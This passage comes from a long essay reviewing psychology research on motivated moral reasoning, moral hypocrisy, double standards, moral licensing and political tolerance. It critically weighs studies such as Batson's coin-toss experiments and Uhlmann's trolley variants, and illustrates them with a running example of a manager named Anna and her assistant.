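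Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But their search for support is biased. They remember facts and rules that help, miss others that don't, and never notice that they would have remembered different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Because everything they found seems reasonable, they feel objective.

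In experiments by Kunda and her colleagues, students who had been led to think introversion was desirable were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts. In related experiments, students also rated themselves as more introverted. But extraverts always rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, so students' memories limited how far their views of themselves could shift. People have more freedom when a word is vague. Kunda cites research in which people were more likely to consider themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, and less likely once the researchers supplied a definition. People have similar freedom in deciding what counts as "fair", a word at least as vague as "sensitive".

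### Principles that depend on who dies

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested whether people use moral principles selectively. They first asked 238 Californian students which facts about a victim should matter in deciding whether to harm people for the greater good. Eighty-seven per cent said race should not matter, and 87 per cent said the same of nationality. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers.

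Another 88 students read a version of the footbridge case in which a character throws a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half, the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic, while for the rest he was Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers never mentioned race but expected the names to suggest it. The students judged whether the act was justified and moral. They also rated general statements, such as the claim that we should never violate core principles like not killing innocent people, even for a better result. The researchers combined the answers into one score for consequentialism, here the view that it can be right to sacrifice a few people to save many.

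Liberal students were more consequentialist when Chip died than when Tyrone did. More conservative students scored about the same either way. The researchers ran a second study with 176 students and members of the public, using a story in which a character throws a badly injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat. They changed only the man's name, and the results followed the same pattern. Of the members of the public, 92 per cent said they would not have answered differently about a man of another race.

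Early in the Iraq war, 144 students read about military leaders who ordered an attack that they knew might kill civilians, because they expected it to save more lives later. In one version, American forces attacked Iraqi insurgents and killed Iraqi civilians, and in the other, insurgents attacked American troops and killed American civilians. Conservatives scored about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of consequentialism when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

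These are examples of selective application, in which people invoke a general principle only when it suits their side. The samples were small, though, and the key comparison in each of the race studies had a p-value of 0.03. Studies large enough to detect an effect reliably usually produce much smaller values. The combined score also mixes students' verdicts about the story with their agreement with general principles. Their answers to the two kinds of question tended to go together, but the paper gives no separate figure for how far their views of the principles moved.

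In a further study, Uhlmann and colleagues tried to create a preference rather than rely on existing ones. Ninety-two students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or multicultural ones, such as "diversity" and "equal". They then read one of the war stories. When the victims were Iraqi, the average score for consequentialism was 4.17 in the patriotic group and 3.59 in the multicultural group. When the victims were American, the groups did not reliably differ. This result deserves little weight because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05) and the technique has a poor record. In 2018, 22 laboratories repeated a well-known 1979 experiment that used scrambled sentences to influence how hostile a man seemed. The original had shifted ratings by about three points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the repetitions shifted them by less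 than a tenth of a point.

### Fairness and money

People also bend fairness norms for money. In *Equity or equality?* (DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2014), participants worked in pairs to earn a reward. The typist transcribed three paragraphs, and the checker transcribed one of the same three. If their versions matched, they earned the money, and the typist chose whether to split it equally or take 75 per cent, in proportion to the work. Most typists took 75 per cent.

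Typists judged the proportional rule fairer and more moral, and checkers preferred the equal one. The researchers asked for these opinions before and after people learned their roles, so they could see the opinions change within minutes. In the last experiment, both partners transcribed a single paragraph, which left typists with no argument for a larger share. According to Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* (2014), 78 per cent of typists then split the money equally, and their moral judgments no longer shifted in their own favour. This fits Kunda's theory, which predicts that people will mostly give up a conclusion they can't justify.

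Other experiments have found people switching between the same two rules. In a bargaining game described in *Egocentric Fairness Perception*, people who cared mainly about their own payoff usually offered equal shares if they had contributed little to the pot, and proportional shares if they had contributed a lot. The researchers warn that they had too few participants to be confident about differences between types of people. *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts* describes "moral opportunists", who always follow whichever of two inequality-reducing rules costs them less. They still give money away, so fairness has some influence on them. *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* found that impartial observers largely agreed on how much each member of a group should contribute, while people with their own money at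 stake disagreed when inequality between them was mild.

Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2020) note in their review, *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements*, that people who play the plaintiff in a lawsuit have a different idea of a fair settlement from people who play the defendant. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested how such disagreements affect bargaining. Pairs of participants used the same case file to negotiate over a motorcyclist's claim against a driver, and paid more in legal costs the longer they took. When participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. People who read the file first had apparently formed a view of the case before they had any reason to favour one side.

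Timing mattered in a similar way in studies that Kunda reviewed. Telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced some biases, but only if they heard this before seeing the evidence. Anna was involved in both episodes from the start, so she never had a chance to consider them neutrally.

Imaginary cases may understate the effect of self-interest. Bocian and colleagues describe an experiment in which students came to a university library owing fines for overdue books. The librarian broke the rules by waiving the fine for half of them. Two minutes after leaving, these students judged her decision more moral than the other students judged her decision to make them pay. People who only imagined the episode showed no such bias, so they evidently did not foresee how being let off would affect them. Teaching people to be impartial does not reliably solve the problem. In *Testing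 Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, a lesson designed to teach impartiality reduced the bias in the first study but not when the researchers repeated the lesson in the fifth.

### Protecting a brother

People can favour someone by changing their view of the facts rather than their principles. Lee and Holyoak (2019), in *But he's my brother*, asked 169 Americans to imagine witnessing a possible crime. In one story, a man in a red cap argues with a drunk man and both disappear into an alley. Moments later, the drunk man is on the ground and the other man has gone. He may have attacked the drunk man or defended himself. Some participants read that the man in the cap was a stranger, and others that he was their brother. Another 327 people read versions in which he had clearly committed the crime, and a third experiment, with 341 people, compared clear and unclear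 facts directly.

The table gives average answers. The first three rows come from the first experiment, the fourth row from the third experiment, and the last row from the second experiment.

| Question | Facts | Stranger | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he commit the crime? (1 to 6) | Unclear | 4.19 | 2.83 |
| How unethical was his behaviour? (1 to 5) | Unclear | 3.79 | 3.11 |
| Would you report him to the police? (1 to 6) | Unclear | 4.41 | 2.57 |
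| How unethical was his behaviour? (1 to 5) | Clear | 4.37 | 4.22 |
| Would you report him to the police? (1 to 6) | Clear | 4.93 | 3.44 |

When the facts were unclear, people gave their brother the benefit of the doubt, thought his behaviour less unethical than a stranger's, and were less willing to report him. These three answers fit together, as coherence-based reasoning would predict. When the facts were clear, people judged the brother's act about as harshly as a stranger's but were still much less willing to go to the police.

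In the second experiment, half the participants said whether they would report the man before they judged his behaviour. Someone who had just decided to protect her brother could have rationalised the decision by calling the crime less serious. Participants did not do this to any measurable extent. People seem to adjust their judgments to fit a conclusion when the facts allow it, and otherwise leave the conflict unresolved.

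However, this may not be a conflict by their own standards. Many people think they have special duties to their family, and "protect your own brother" is a rule they could allow everyone to follow. *What We Owe to Family* found that people think better of someone who helps a relative instead of a stranger than of someone who does the opposite. In Uhlmann and colleagues' first survey, 54 per cent of students said a victim's closeness to the person judging was morally relevant, while 13 per cent said race was. Lee and Holyoak's participants would have been applying a double standard if they objected to a stranger shielding his own brother, but Lee and Holyoak didn't ask them about that.

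People may even approve of reading the evidence generously. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021) found that people demand less evidence for a belief if holding it is morally good, and sometimes think that others ought to hold such a belief even when the evidence is poor. A sister who assumes the best about her brother may know that she is being partial and consider it her duty, unlike the people Kunda describes, who mistake their own bias for objectivity.

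### When people stick to their first answer

Almost everyone in the studies so far judged only one version of a case. Uhlmann and colleagues also gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, on separate pages, and told them not to turn back. Any liberals who believed that race should affect the verdict could therefore answer differently about Chip and Tyrone. But 24 of the students gave exactly the same answers both times, and the others changed very little, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of answers. All the students then wrote that race should not count.

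Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject sacrificing him, and then to reject sacrificing Chip. Those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both sacrifices. Each student judged the two cases consistently, but the name they read first seemed to influence which judgment they made.

The evidence for this influence is weaker than it looks. Uhlmann and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.03, but their analysis appears to have counted each student's two nearly identical answers as independent. Correcting for that would raise the p-value to roughly 0.13. The correlation is clearly very high, but part of it is to be expected, because half the questions were general statements that students rated twice within a few minutes.

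Eftedal and Thomsen (2021), in *Motivated moral judgments about freedom of speech*, found much the same in a larger set of studies. They used people's political views and support for hierarchy between social groups to predict which speech those people would want to protect. In the first study, people who had already judged restrictions on speech they disliked were less harsh about restrictions on speech they liked. The influence also worked in the other direction.

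In the next two studies, participants judged two versions of one scenario that differed only in the ideological direction of the speech. Their politics shaped the first judgment, and they kept the second consistent with it, even though their politics alone would have led them to judge the second version the other way. The order of the versions therefore strongly affected the answers. Suppose a left-wing participant first reads that a university has cancelled a right-wing speaker, and she doesn't much mind. She will then be fairly relaxed when it cancels a left-wing speaker. If she reads about the left-wing speaker first, she objects, and then feels she has to object on behalf of the right-wing speaker too.

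Two further studies found broad support for giving both sides of a contested issue equal rights to speak, including when the researchers stated the principle without an example. Most participants therefore accepted a norm they had not applied consistently in their first judgments. According to Aarhus University's summary, *New publication from Lotte Thomsen in Cognition*, people across the political spectrum show the bias, believe they are unbiased, and try to correct for the bias when it might become apparent.

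In the sixth study, this restraint weakened substantially for speech that most people consider too extreme, so the principle protected the least popular speakers least. Perhaps people didn't think that a principle about contested issues covered such speech, or they expected nobody to complain if they made an exception.

The wish to be consistent leads people to extend their first judgment to later cases, and that judgment may be the less generous one. In these studies, it made people more tolerant of speech they disliked if they had begun by defending speech they liked, but less protective of their own side if they had begun by accepting a restriction on their opponents.

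### Whether a double standard shows bias

Someone who judges two sides differently may be applying one principle to different beliefs about the facts. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s raised this objection against all the research on motivated reasoning. They argued that people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem likely, not because they wanted them to be true.

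Lee and Holyoak acknowledge that prior beliefs could explain their results on ambiguous crimes. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a stranger in a quarrel would attack the other man, but only a 20 per cent chance that her brother would. Suppose also that the other man is twice as likely to be found on the ground if he was attacked. When he is found there, she should be 67 per cent sure that the stranger attacked him but only 33 per cent sure that her brother did, even though she treats the evidence the same way in both cases. Prior beliefs do not explain the experiments in which the brother was plainly guilty, but a sense of duty to family may be enough to explain those.

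The war study has a similar weakness. The principle it tested allows some innocent deaths for the sake of a greater good, so people have to decide whether the attack serves one. A conservative student who believed that American troops were protecting Iraqis and that insurgents were terrorising them could approve of the Americans' attack and condemn the insurgents' without caring which country the victims came from. The two versions swapped the attackers and their targets as well as the victims, so the study can't separate the effect of the victims' nationality from the effect of students' beliefs about which attack served a greater good.

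The race studies are harder to explain this way. A person's name has little bearing on whether it is right to sacrifice them, although liberal students may have suspected that a character who would kill Tyrone to save the New York Philharmonic was racist. That suspicion could justify judging the character more harshly, but not changing one's view of whether it is ever right to sacrifice innocent people for the greater good.

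People sometimes fit their factual beliefs to their moral views, too. Lee and Holyoak cite a 2013 study by Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto in which essays that changed people's moral views of the death penalty also changed their beliefs about its consequences. They also cite an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people a video of a protest and told them different things about its cause. People interpreted the same behaviour by protesters and police differently depending on whether they sympathised with that cause. Two partisans may therefore apply their principles correctly to the facts as they see them, but disagree about those facts because each first decided who was in the right.

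Reversing the order of the cases is a good way to tell the explanations apart. Someone who believes that one kind of speech does more harm than another has the same reason to treat them differently whichever she reads about first. Eftedal and Thomsen's participants mostly did not insist on a difference once they saw both versions, so they weren't prepared to defend at least part of their double standard. Some may have repeated their first answer to save effort, but that would not easily explain why participants were less consistent about extreme speech.

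### What kind of consistency people defend

If people wanted all their moral judgments to agree, those who read only about Tyrone would have had a reason to ask how they would judge someone like Chip. Few seem to have done so effectively, since 92 per cent of participants in the lifeboat study said the victim's race made no difference, yet the liberals as a group were less willing to sacrifice Tyrone than Chip. They sincerely held the principle that race should not matter, and assumed without checking that they were following it.

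People do care about agreement between judgments they can see together. This concern appears even on questionnaires, where nobody argues back, so it is not purely for show. Eftedal and Thomsen suggest that many people want to hide their bias from others and perhaps from themselves. The dispassionate observer in Kunda's theory could be a real or imagined critic. In both cases, people need a position that will survive the challenges they expect, and they have little reason to worry about a conflict that nobody is likely to raise.

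Such a concern can still help Anna's assistant. She has already condemned her manager, so if the assistant speaks up that afternoon, she may feel bound to condemn herself too. If she had overruled the assistant in the morning and decided that busy people can't hear everyone out, she might have found it harder to resent her manager later. She would be equally consistent either way, but the assistant would get his hearing only in the first case.

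## Whether people act on the standards they profess

Suppose Anna admits that her assistant deserved a hearing, and apologises to him. Under step 5 of the extension argument, she must also hear him out next time, even if she is in a hurry and doesn't like his plan. Psychologists have often studied word-deed inconsistency by giving people a small, private chance to be unfair and then asking them what would have been right.

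### Batson's coin

The best-known experiments are by Daniel Batson and his colleagues at the University of Kansas. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes how each participant, alone behind a closed door, divided two tasks between herself and another participant. One task was easy and could win her a ticket in a raffle for 30 dollars, while the other was tedious and earned nothing. She would never meet the other participant, who wouldn't know that anybody had made a choice.

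*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports that 16 of 20 women took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. In a second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin as a fair way to decide, but let each of 20 women choose whether to flip one. Ten did, and nine of them took the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1 per cent.

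Some of the women who lost the toss almost certainly ignored it, but ten people are far too few to show how common this is. If a proportion c of losers cheat, a share of (1 + c)/2 of all flippers should get the better task. Nine of the ten did, which gives c = 0.8. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for nine out of ten runs from about 55 per cent to nearly 100, so c could be anything from about 0.1 to 1. The evidence for the bias itself is stronger, because Batson's group found it again in several later versions of the experiment.

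People who flipped the coin rated the morality of their decision at 7.11 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.56 among people who hadn't used it. Yet about 90 per cent of each group had taken the better task. Batson used the term "moral hypocrisy" for the desire to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral, and he saw it as the motive here.

These participants most needed to convince themselves, since nobody else was in the room. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways they might have done this. They might have misread their own behaviour, for instance by deciding only after the toss that tails gave them the better task. Or they might have known what they did and avoided comparing it with their standard. To rule out misreading, the researchers labelled each side of the coin to show who got the better task,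 but this made no difference to the results.

To make the comparison harder to avoid, they hung a mirror in the room, because earlier experiments had found that people who can see themselves cheat less. The flippers' bias vanished, with half of them taking the better task, and they rated the morality of their decision at 8.80. When the researchers left out the reminder that a coin toss was fair, however, the bias partly returned despite the mirror, and four of about 14 people said that the most moral thing was to give oneself the better task. The groups were again small, but *I Came, I Saw, I Helped* (Lewis, Elmore and colleagues, 2021), a study designed to reduce the pressure to please an experimenter, also found that self-awareness made people more helpful.

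*Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (Batson, Thompson and Chen, 2002) tested whether the flippers' high opinion of themselves came from those who had won the toss honestly. As Sie explains, the researchers secretly watched the participants to separate the cheats from the honest winners. People who flipped the coin and then ignored the result still rated their decision at 5.56, well above the 3.89 of those who had taken the better task without flipping. The study also found no support for the idea that people cheated because they had forgotten the social standard.

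### Whether the flippers meant to be fair

Batson's interpretation suggests that people flip the coin for show. Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, think instead that people flip it hoping to win fairly, and look for an excuse only after they lose. Winning a toss is the ideal result because it brings the better task without guilt. When people rated how happy each outcome would make them, winning the better task by a toss scored 5.91 out of 7, taking it without a toss scored 5.24, and losing it by a toss scored 3.58.

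*We All Want to Be Good*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the two researchers, describes an experiment that offered 804 people a randomiser to decide who would get a task with a possible ten-dollar bonus. The researchers told them that the randomiser's decision would be final. Sixty-two per cent used it, which they would have had no reason to do if they planned to ignore a bad result.

In another of their studies, people could ignore the result, and 54 per cent used the randomiser. About half of the losers who went on to assign the tasks gave the other person the better one. If half of all losers cheat, three-quarters of the people who use a fair randomiser will end up with the better task, so a bias like the one Batson found can appear even if everybody starts out sincere. If many people had wanted the randomiser only to look fair, a larger share should have used it when they could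 ignore the result than when they couldn't. The share was not larger, though the two figures come from different studies.

Some of Batson's own later work supports this. Sie describes a version in which participants could ask the experimenter to flip the coin, which made cheating impossible. Eighty per cent of those who wanted a toss did so. The figure fell to 25 per cent when the researchers added that poor work on the dull task would bring mild electric shocks, and half the participants then took the better task without a toss. Batson's group called this "overpowered integrity". By contrast, *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies with 320 people in total. In one, people let a coin decide their payoffs only if they could fudge the result. That behaviour seems calculated, and it is hard to reconcile with the 62 per cent who accepted a binding draw.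 Lin and Miller's result probably deserves more weight because it came from a much larger sample, but both kinds of people may exist.

The difference matters for Anna. The philosophy paper *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* distinguishes hypocrisy from weakness of will and from changes of mind, and someone who sincerely means to follow the coin but can't bear to is closer to being weak-willed. If that is Anna's problem, she could commit herself in advance, perhaps by scheduling a weekly meeting with her assistant, whereas a hypocrite would avoid any commitment she couldn't get out of.

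Sie doubts that the participants did anything wrong. Suppose you kneel to help a stranger pick up spilt groceries and notice an expensive bracelet. It would be awkward just to grab it if someone else saw it at the same instant, but few people would think you owed her a coin toss if she arrived a moment later. Batson's participants, who made their choice alone, were arguably in the position of the person who gets there first. When they called an equal chance the most moral option, they may have meant only that it would be admirable. Sie concludes that people care so much about morality that merely labelling a principle "moral" changes what some of them do and leads others to deceive themselves.

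This is a good answer to the view that people care only about appearances. It helps the extension argument less, because a standard that people admire without feeling bound by it may not change much of what they do. People seem to claim such standards readily. In *What we say and what we do*, one group imagined having £20 that they could give up to protect another person from harm, and only 7 per cent said they would keep any of it. In a second group, who faced the real choice, everybody kept some, and the average was £12.52. People may state such high standards for social reasons. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, suggest that a person who admits to flexible standards can face worse social consequences than one who professes strict standards and breaks them.

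### Judging oneself and one's own side

Anna may also overrule her assistant and then judge herself more gently than she would judge anyone else. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno of Northeastern University studied this with a version of Batson's task in which some participants gave themselves the easier task and others watched a stranger do so. According to News@Northeastern's *Moral Hypocrisy is Deliberative, Finds Northeastern University Researcher* (2008), people thought the choice fairer when they had made it themselves. But when they had to remember a string of digits while judging, they judged their own choice to be as unfair as a stranger's. This technique, called cognitive load, leaves less capacity for reasoning.

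Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people immediately react badly to unfairness, even their own, and then reason their way to a milder view. If so, Anna might do better to trust her first twinge of guilt than to think it over. In *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008), a blog post about this experiment, Schwitzgebel suggested that moral reflection sometimes improves behaviour and sometimes only strengthens people's rationalisations, and that it was far from clear which happens more often.

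*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect of cognitive load in 150 Chinese students, who judged misdeeds in stories about themselves and about others. In a later experiment, students could let a random draw assign them one of two tasks, but the researchers had rigged it to give them maths problems. Fewer students ignored the draw when under cognitive load. But when pictures of violence and frightening animals had put students in a bad mood, those under load favoured themselves more than the control group did when judging misdeeds, and were no more honest about the draw.

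These effects are suspiciously large. In the first experiment, load reduced the double standard by about 1.5 standard deviations, yet students who had to remember complicated strings rated the interference with their reading at only 2.9 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for students with easy strings. A distraction that people barely notice shouldn't nearly eliminate a bias. The idea that thinking creates the double standard is plausible but needs a large, independent replication.

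In Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2007 study, people were also lenient towards members of their own group, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* notes that it had only 76 participants. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated it online with 610 Americans, whom they divided into "overestimators" and "underestimators" after a dot-counting task. On average, participants who had taken the easy task judged outsiders' choices to be as fair as their own and their group's. Only people who identified strongly with their new group favoured it. In a second experiment, with 606 Democrats and Republicans, participants judged the other party's members to be less fair, although the choice had nothing to do with politics. Most people may care too little about an arbitrary group to apply the double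 standard they apply to political opponents.

Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found in *Being good to look good* that people who described themselves as more moral judged others' wrongdoing more harshly than their own, particularly if they cared a lot about their reputation. Anna's confidence that she is fair therefore doesn't guarantee that she is.

### Children who know the rule

Children also fall short of their own standards, but apparently without deceiving themselves. In 2013, Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris asked children aged three to eight how they should share stickers with another child. Even the youngest said that they and other children should share equally. But when they had stickers to share, children under seven mostly kept more for themselves, while seven- and eight-year-olds tended to share equally.

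Two findings count against the explanation that young children mean to share but can't resist temptation. In a second study, the three- to six-year-olds correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, and in the first, a test of self-control didn't explain why older children did better. Smith, Blake and Harris concluded that children know the norm by the age of three and give it more weight as they get older. This is mildly encouraging for step 5, because it suggests that children can start by merely stating a norm and later act on it. It also shows that they can agree with a norm, and recognise that it applies to them, for years without acting on it.

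### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

If Anna gives her assistant a hearing on Monday, she may feel entitled to skip it on Tuesday. Psychologists call this moral licensing. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) describes a well-known 2001 study by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, in which people who had picked a Black woman in an imaginary recruitment task were then more willing to prefer a white man for a second job. They had apparently shown that they weren't prejudiced, so they worried less about seeming prejudiced.

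The licensing effect has replicated poorly. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the 2001 study online and found no consistent effect, and FORRT lists their study as a failed replication. Chambers also notes substantial publication bias in the field, with journals more likely to publish studies that found licensing.

A 2025 meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants may explain the mixed results. When somebody was plainly watching or would see the answers, people who had done a good deed then behaved less well than people who hadn't (Hedges' g = 0.65, a measure nearly the same as Cohen's d). When nobody was watching, the difference was much smaller (g = 0.13). After a correction for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 with observation and about zero without it. People may therefore behave less well after a good deed because they have earned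 a good reputation with others, rather than because they have proved something to themselves.

This would explain failures online, where participants rarely feel watched. But the estimate for people under observation rests on only 11 results from 546 people, and after the correction its plausible range is 0.00 to 0.79. The observed and unobserved experiments may also differ in other ways, since nobody assigned them to those conditions at random. There is little reason to expect Anna to treat her assistant worse because she was privately pleased with herself on Monday. The risk may be greater if her whole team saw her being considerate.

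### Reminding people of what they preach

Some experiments try to get people to act on their standards by making them notice when they haven't. In the induced-hypocrisy procedure, which grew out of dissonance theory, participants publicly recommend something they believe in and then recall times when they failed to do it themselves. In 1994, Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and their colleagues had some students record a talk urging teenagers to use condoms and then list occasions when they hadn't used one. Afterwards, all the students could buy condoms cheaply and in private. Of those who had done both tasks, 83 per cent bought condoms, compared with 33 per cent of those who only gave the talk, 50 per cent of those who only recalled their lapses, and 44 per cent of those who did neither.

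Commitment to the principle was not enough, since giving the talk helped only when combined with the reminder. Similarly, Batson's mirror worked only when participants had also heard that a coin toss was fair. Each group had only about 18 students, however, so a few people could have changed the figures considerably. A 1992 experiment on saving water gave a less clear-cut result. Women who both signed a poster in favour of short showers and answered questions about their own wasteful ones took the shortest showers, but the showers of women who did only one of these things were intermediate in length between theirs and those of women who did neither.

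A 2019 meta-analysis by Daniel Priolo and colleagues, covering three decades of research on induced hypocrisy, found that the procedure changed both people's intentions and their behaviour on average. This is probably the best experimental evidence that showing people the inconsistency between their words and actions can improve their conduct. However, the research comes from the same tradition as the essay experiments, whose most important result failed to replicate when 39 laboratories tested it together, and nobody has tested induced hypocrisy on that scale.

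People can also relieve the discomfort by doing an unrelated good deed. In a 1997 follow-up, Stone and colleagues gave some students who had faced their own hypocrisy about condoms a chance to donate to a homeless shelter. Many donated when that was their only option, but most bought condoms when they could do either. Anna might likewise take her assistant out to lunch if he has no plan waiting for her approval.

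### Ethics professors and their students

If reflection reliably improved behaviour, people who reflect on ethics for a living should behave better than others. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this by comparing several hundred American professors on matters such as voting, answering students' emails and giving to charity. Ethicists behaved no better overall than other philosophers or professors in other fields. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that obscure ethics books, which mainly specialists borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

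The clearest gap between opinion and behaviour concerned meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other fields. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 33 and 45 per cent in the other two groups, and these differences were too small to rule out chance. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. The exception was meat, which the ethicists disapproved of more and also reported eating less.

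Comparisons like these can't show what ethicists would have done without their training. People who feel tempted to behave badly may be drawn to the subject. A 2020 study by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem by assigning 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, discussed the topic for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video. The researchers collected 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating it, but stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Forty-three per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

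A second study, in 2021, used an essay by the philosopher James Rachels that closely resembles the extension argument. Rachels starts from a principle nearly everyone accepts, that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. He argues that factory farming violates this principle, which gives us a reason to stop eating meat. After reading and discussing the essay, 54 per cent of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, up from 37 per cent. Half the students also watched footage of factory farms, but this made no detectable difference to their opinions. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers obtained, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases, while students who hadn't taken the class bought as much as before.

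These results are unusually good evidence because the students were spending their own money on ordinary lunches, and nobody was asking about their principles when they paid. The change was modest, though, and some students may have eaten their meat elsewhere. The researchers also couldn't tell which part of the teaching caused the change. Students may have been persuaded by the argument, or they may just have picked up the impression that thoughtful people were giving up meat.

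It is less clear whether such changes last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues reported in 2023 that students who heard a single talk about meat were still buying less of it three years later. The study shows that a new habit can last, but since the talk was about climate change and health, it doesn't show that students will keep up a habit they adopted because a moral argument persuaded them.

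## Whether people who value liberty and fairness extend them to others

The extension argument ends with the conclusion that other people's liberty deserves respect. Anna probably has nothing against her assistant, but in politics the liberty in question often belongs to people whom much of the public dislikes or fears. Social scientists have asked the public about such people since the 1950s.

### Democratic principles and particular cases

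Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed random samples of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each of the general principles of democracy, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support.

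The voters also judged ten specific statements whose answers seem to follow from the principles. Some were about who may vote, for instance whether only taxpayers should decide a city referendum on spending taxes. Others were about whether a Communist should be free to make a speech, or a black person to run for mayor. Agreement did not reach 90 per cent on any of the ten. A majority gave the undemocratic answer to four statements in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee.

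These percentages describe whole samples, but they also set a minimum for how many individuals held both views. Among the better-educated voters in Ann Arbor, 75.8 per cent wanted only taxpayers to vote in such a referendum. If about 5 per cent of them rejected the principle of equal influence, as in the sample as a whole, then at least 70 per cent must have accepted the principle and also wanted to restrict the vote to taxpayers.

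Some of this widespread case-principle inconsistency may be only apparent. Prothro and Grigg acknowledge that limiting the vote to taxpayers might be good policy, and that it conflicts only with an unqualified principle. A voter who would have added "normally" to the principle did not contradict herself. In 1960, someone could also have wanted to keep an elected Communist out of office because she expected him to abolish elections. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, questioned the study's theory and evidence. An innocent explanation is much harder to find for the 42.0 per cent of Tallahassee voters who would not let a black person run for mayor.

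Better-educated people gave more democratic answers to all ten questions, even when Prothro and Grigg compared people with similar incomes or from the same town. The researchers concluded that these people better understood what the principles logically imply. As evidence, they noted that the highly educated were the most opposed to restricting the vote to well-informed people, even though they were the least likely to lose the vote under such a rule. This is modest support for the extension argument. But education also changes whom people meet and what their friends find acceptable, and most of the highly educated still wanted to exclude people who paid no tax.

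People sometimes behaved better than their survey answers suggested. A few months before the survey, a black candidate had campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg thought that many people with undemocratic opinions were too apathetic to act on them.

### The groups people like least

Later surveys seemed to show that Americans were becoming more tolerant, because more of them would let Communists and atheists speak in public. The political scientists John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus argued in 1979 that much of this increase was an illusion. Many people had stopped worrying about Communists, so letting them speak no longer required tolerance.

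They therefore asked people in a national survey to choose the group they liked least from a list running from the far left to the far right, then asked what its members should be allowed to do. About half of respondents would let them make a speech in their city, about a third would let them hold a rally, and fewer than a fifth would let one of them teach in a public school. This tests the extension argument better than the earlier questions did, because people who sympathise with a group don't need a general principle to want it to be free.

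The General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' answers to the same questions since the 1970s, shows a similar split. Support for letting Communists and opponents of religion speak has grown a great deal, but support for letting racists speak has not grown and has fallen in recent years. Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Morris Levy, who analysed these trends in 2022, found that liberals and university graduates had lost much of their lead in tolerance when the speech was racist. Some of these people would say that they are protecting equality, which is also a democratic principle. Even so, the pattern resembles that among Eftedal and Thomsen's participants, who defended free speech less consistently when they thought the speech extreme.

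A few people in such surveys would allow everything they are asked about, and the political scientists Jeffery Mondak and Mitchell Sanders argued that only these people are truly tolerant. In *On the nature of tolerance*, Gibson used Russian and American data to reply that most of them had probably not been asked about enough cases. If he is right, nearly everyone would refuse to allow something.

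### Whether tolerance or intolerance gives way more easily

The extension argument is about what happens when people think further, but a survey records their first answer. In a 1996 survey experiment, the political scientist James Gibson treated Russians' first answers as an "opening bid." Participants named groups they disliked, then imagined that the authorities in Moscow had kept one of these groups off the ballot for a parliamentary election. After saying whether they supported the ban, they heard three arguments for the opposite position and could change their answer after each one.

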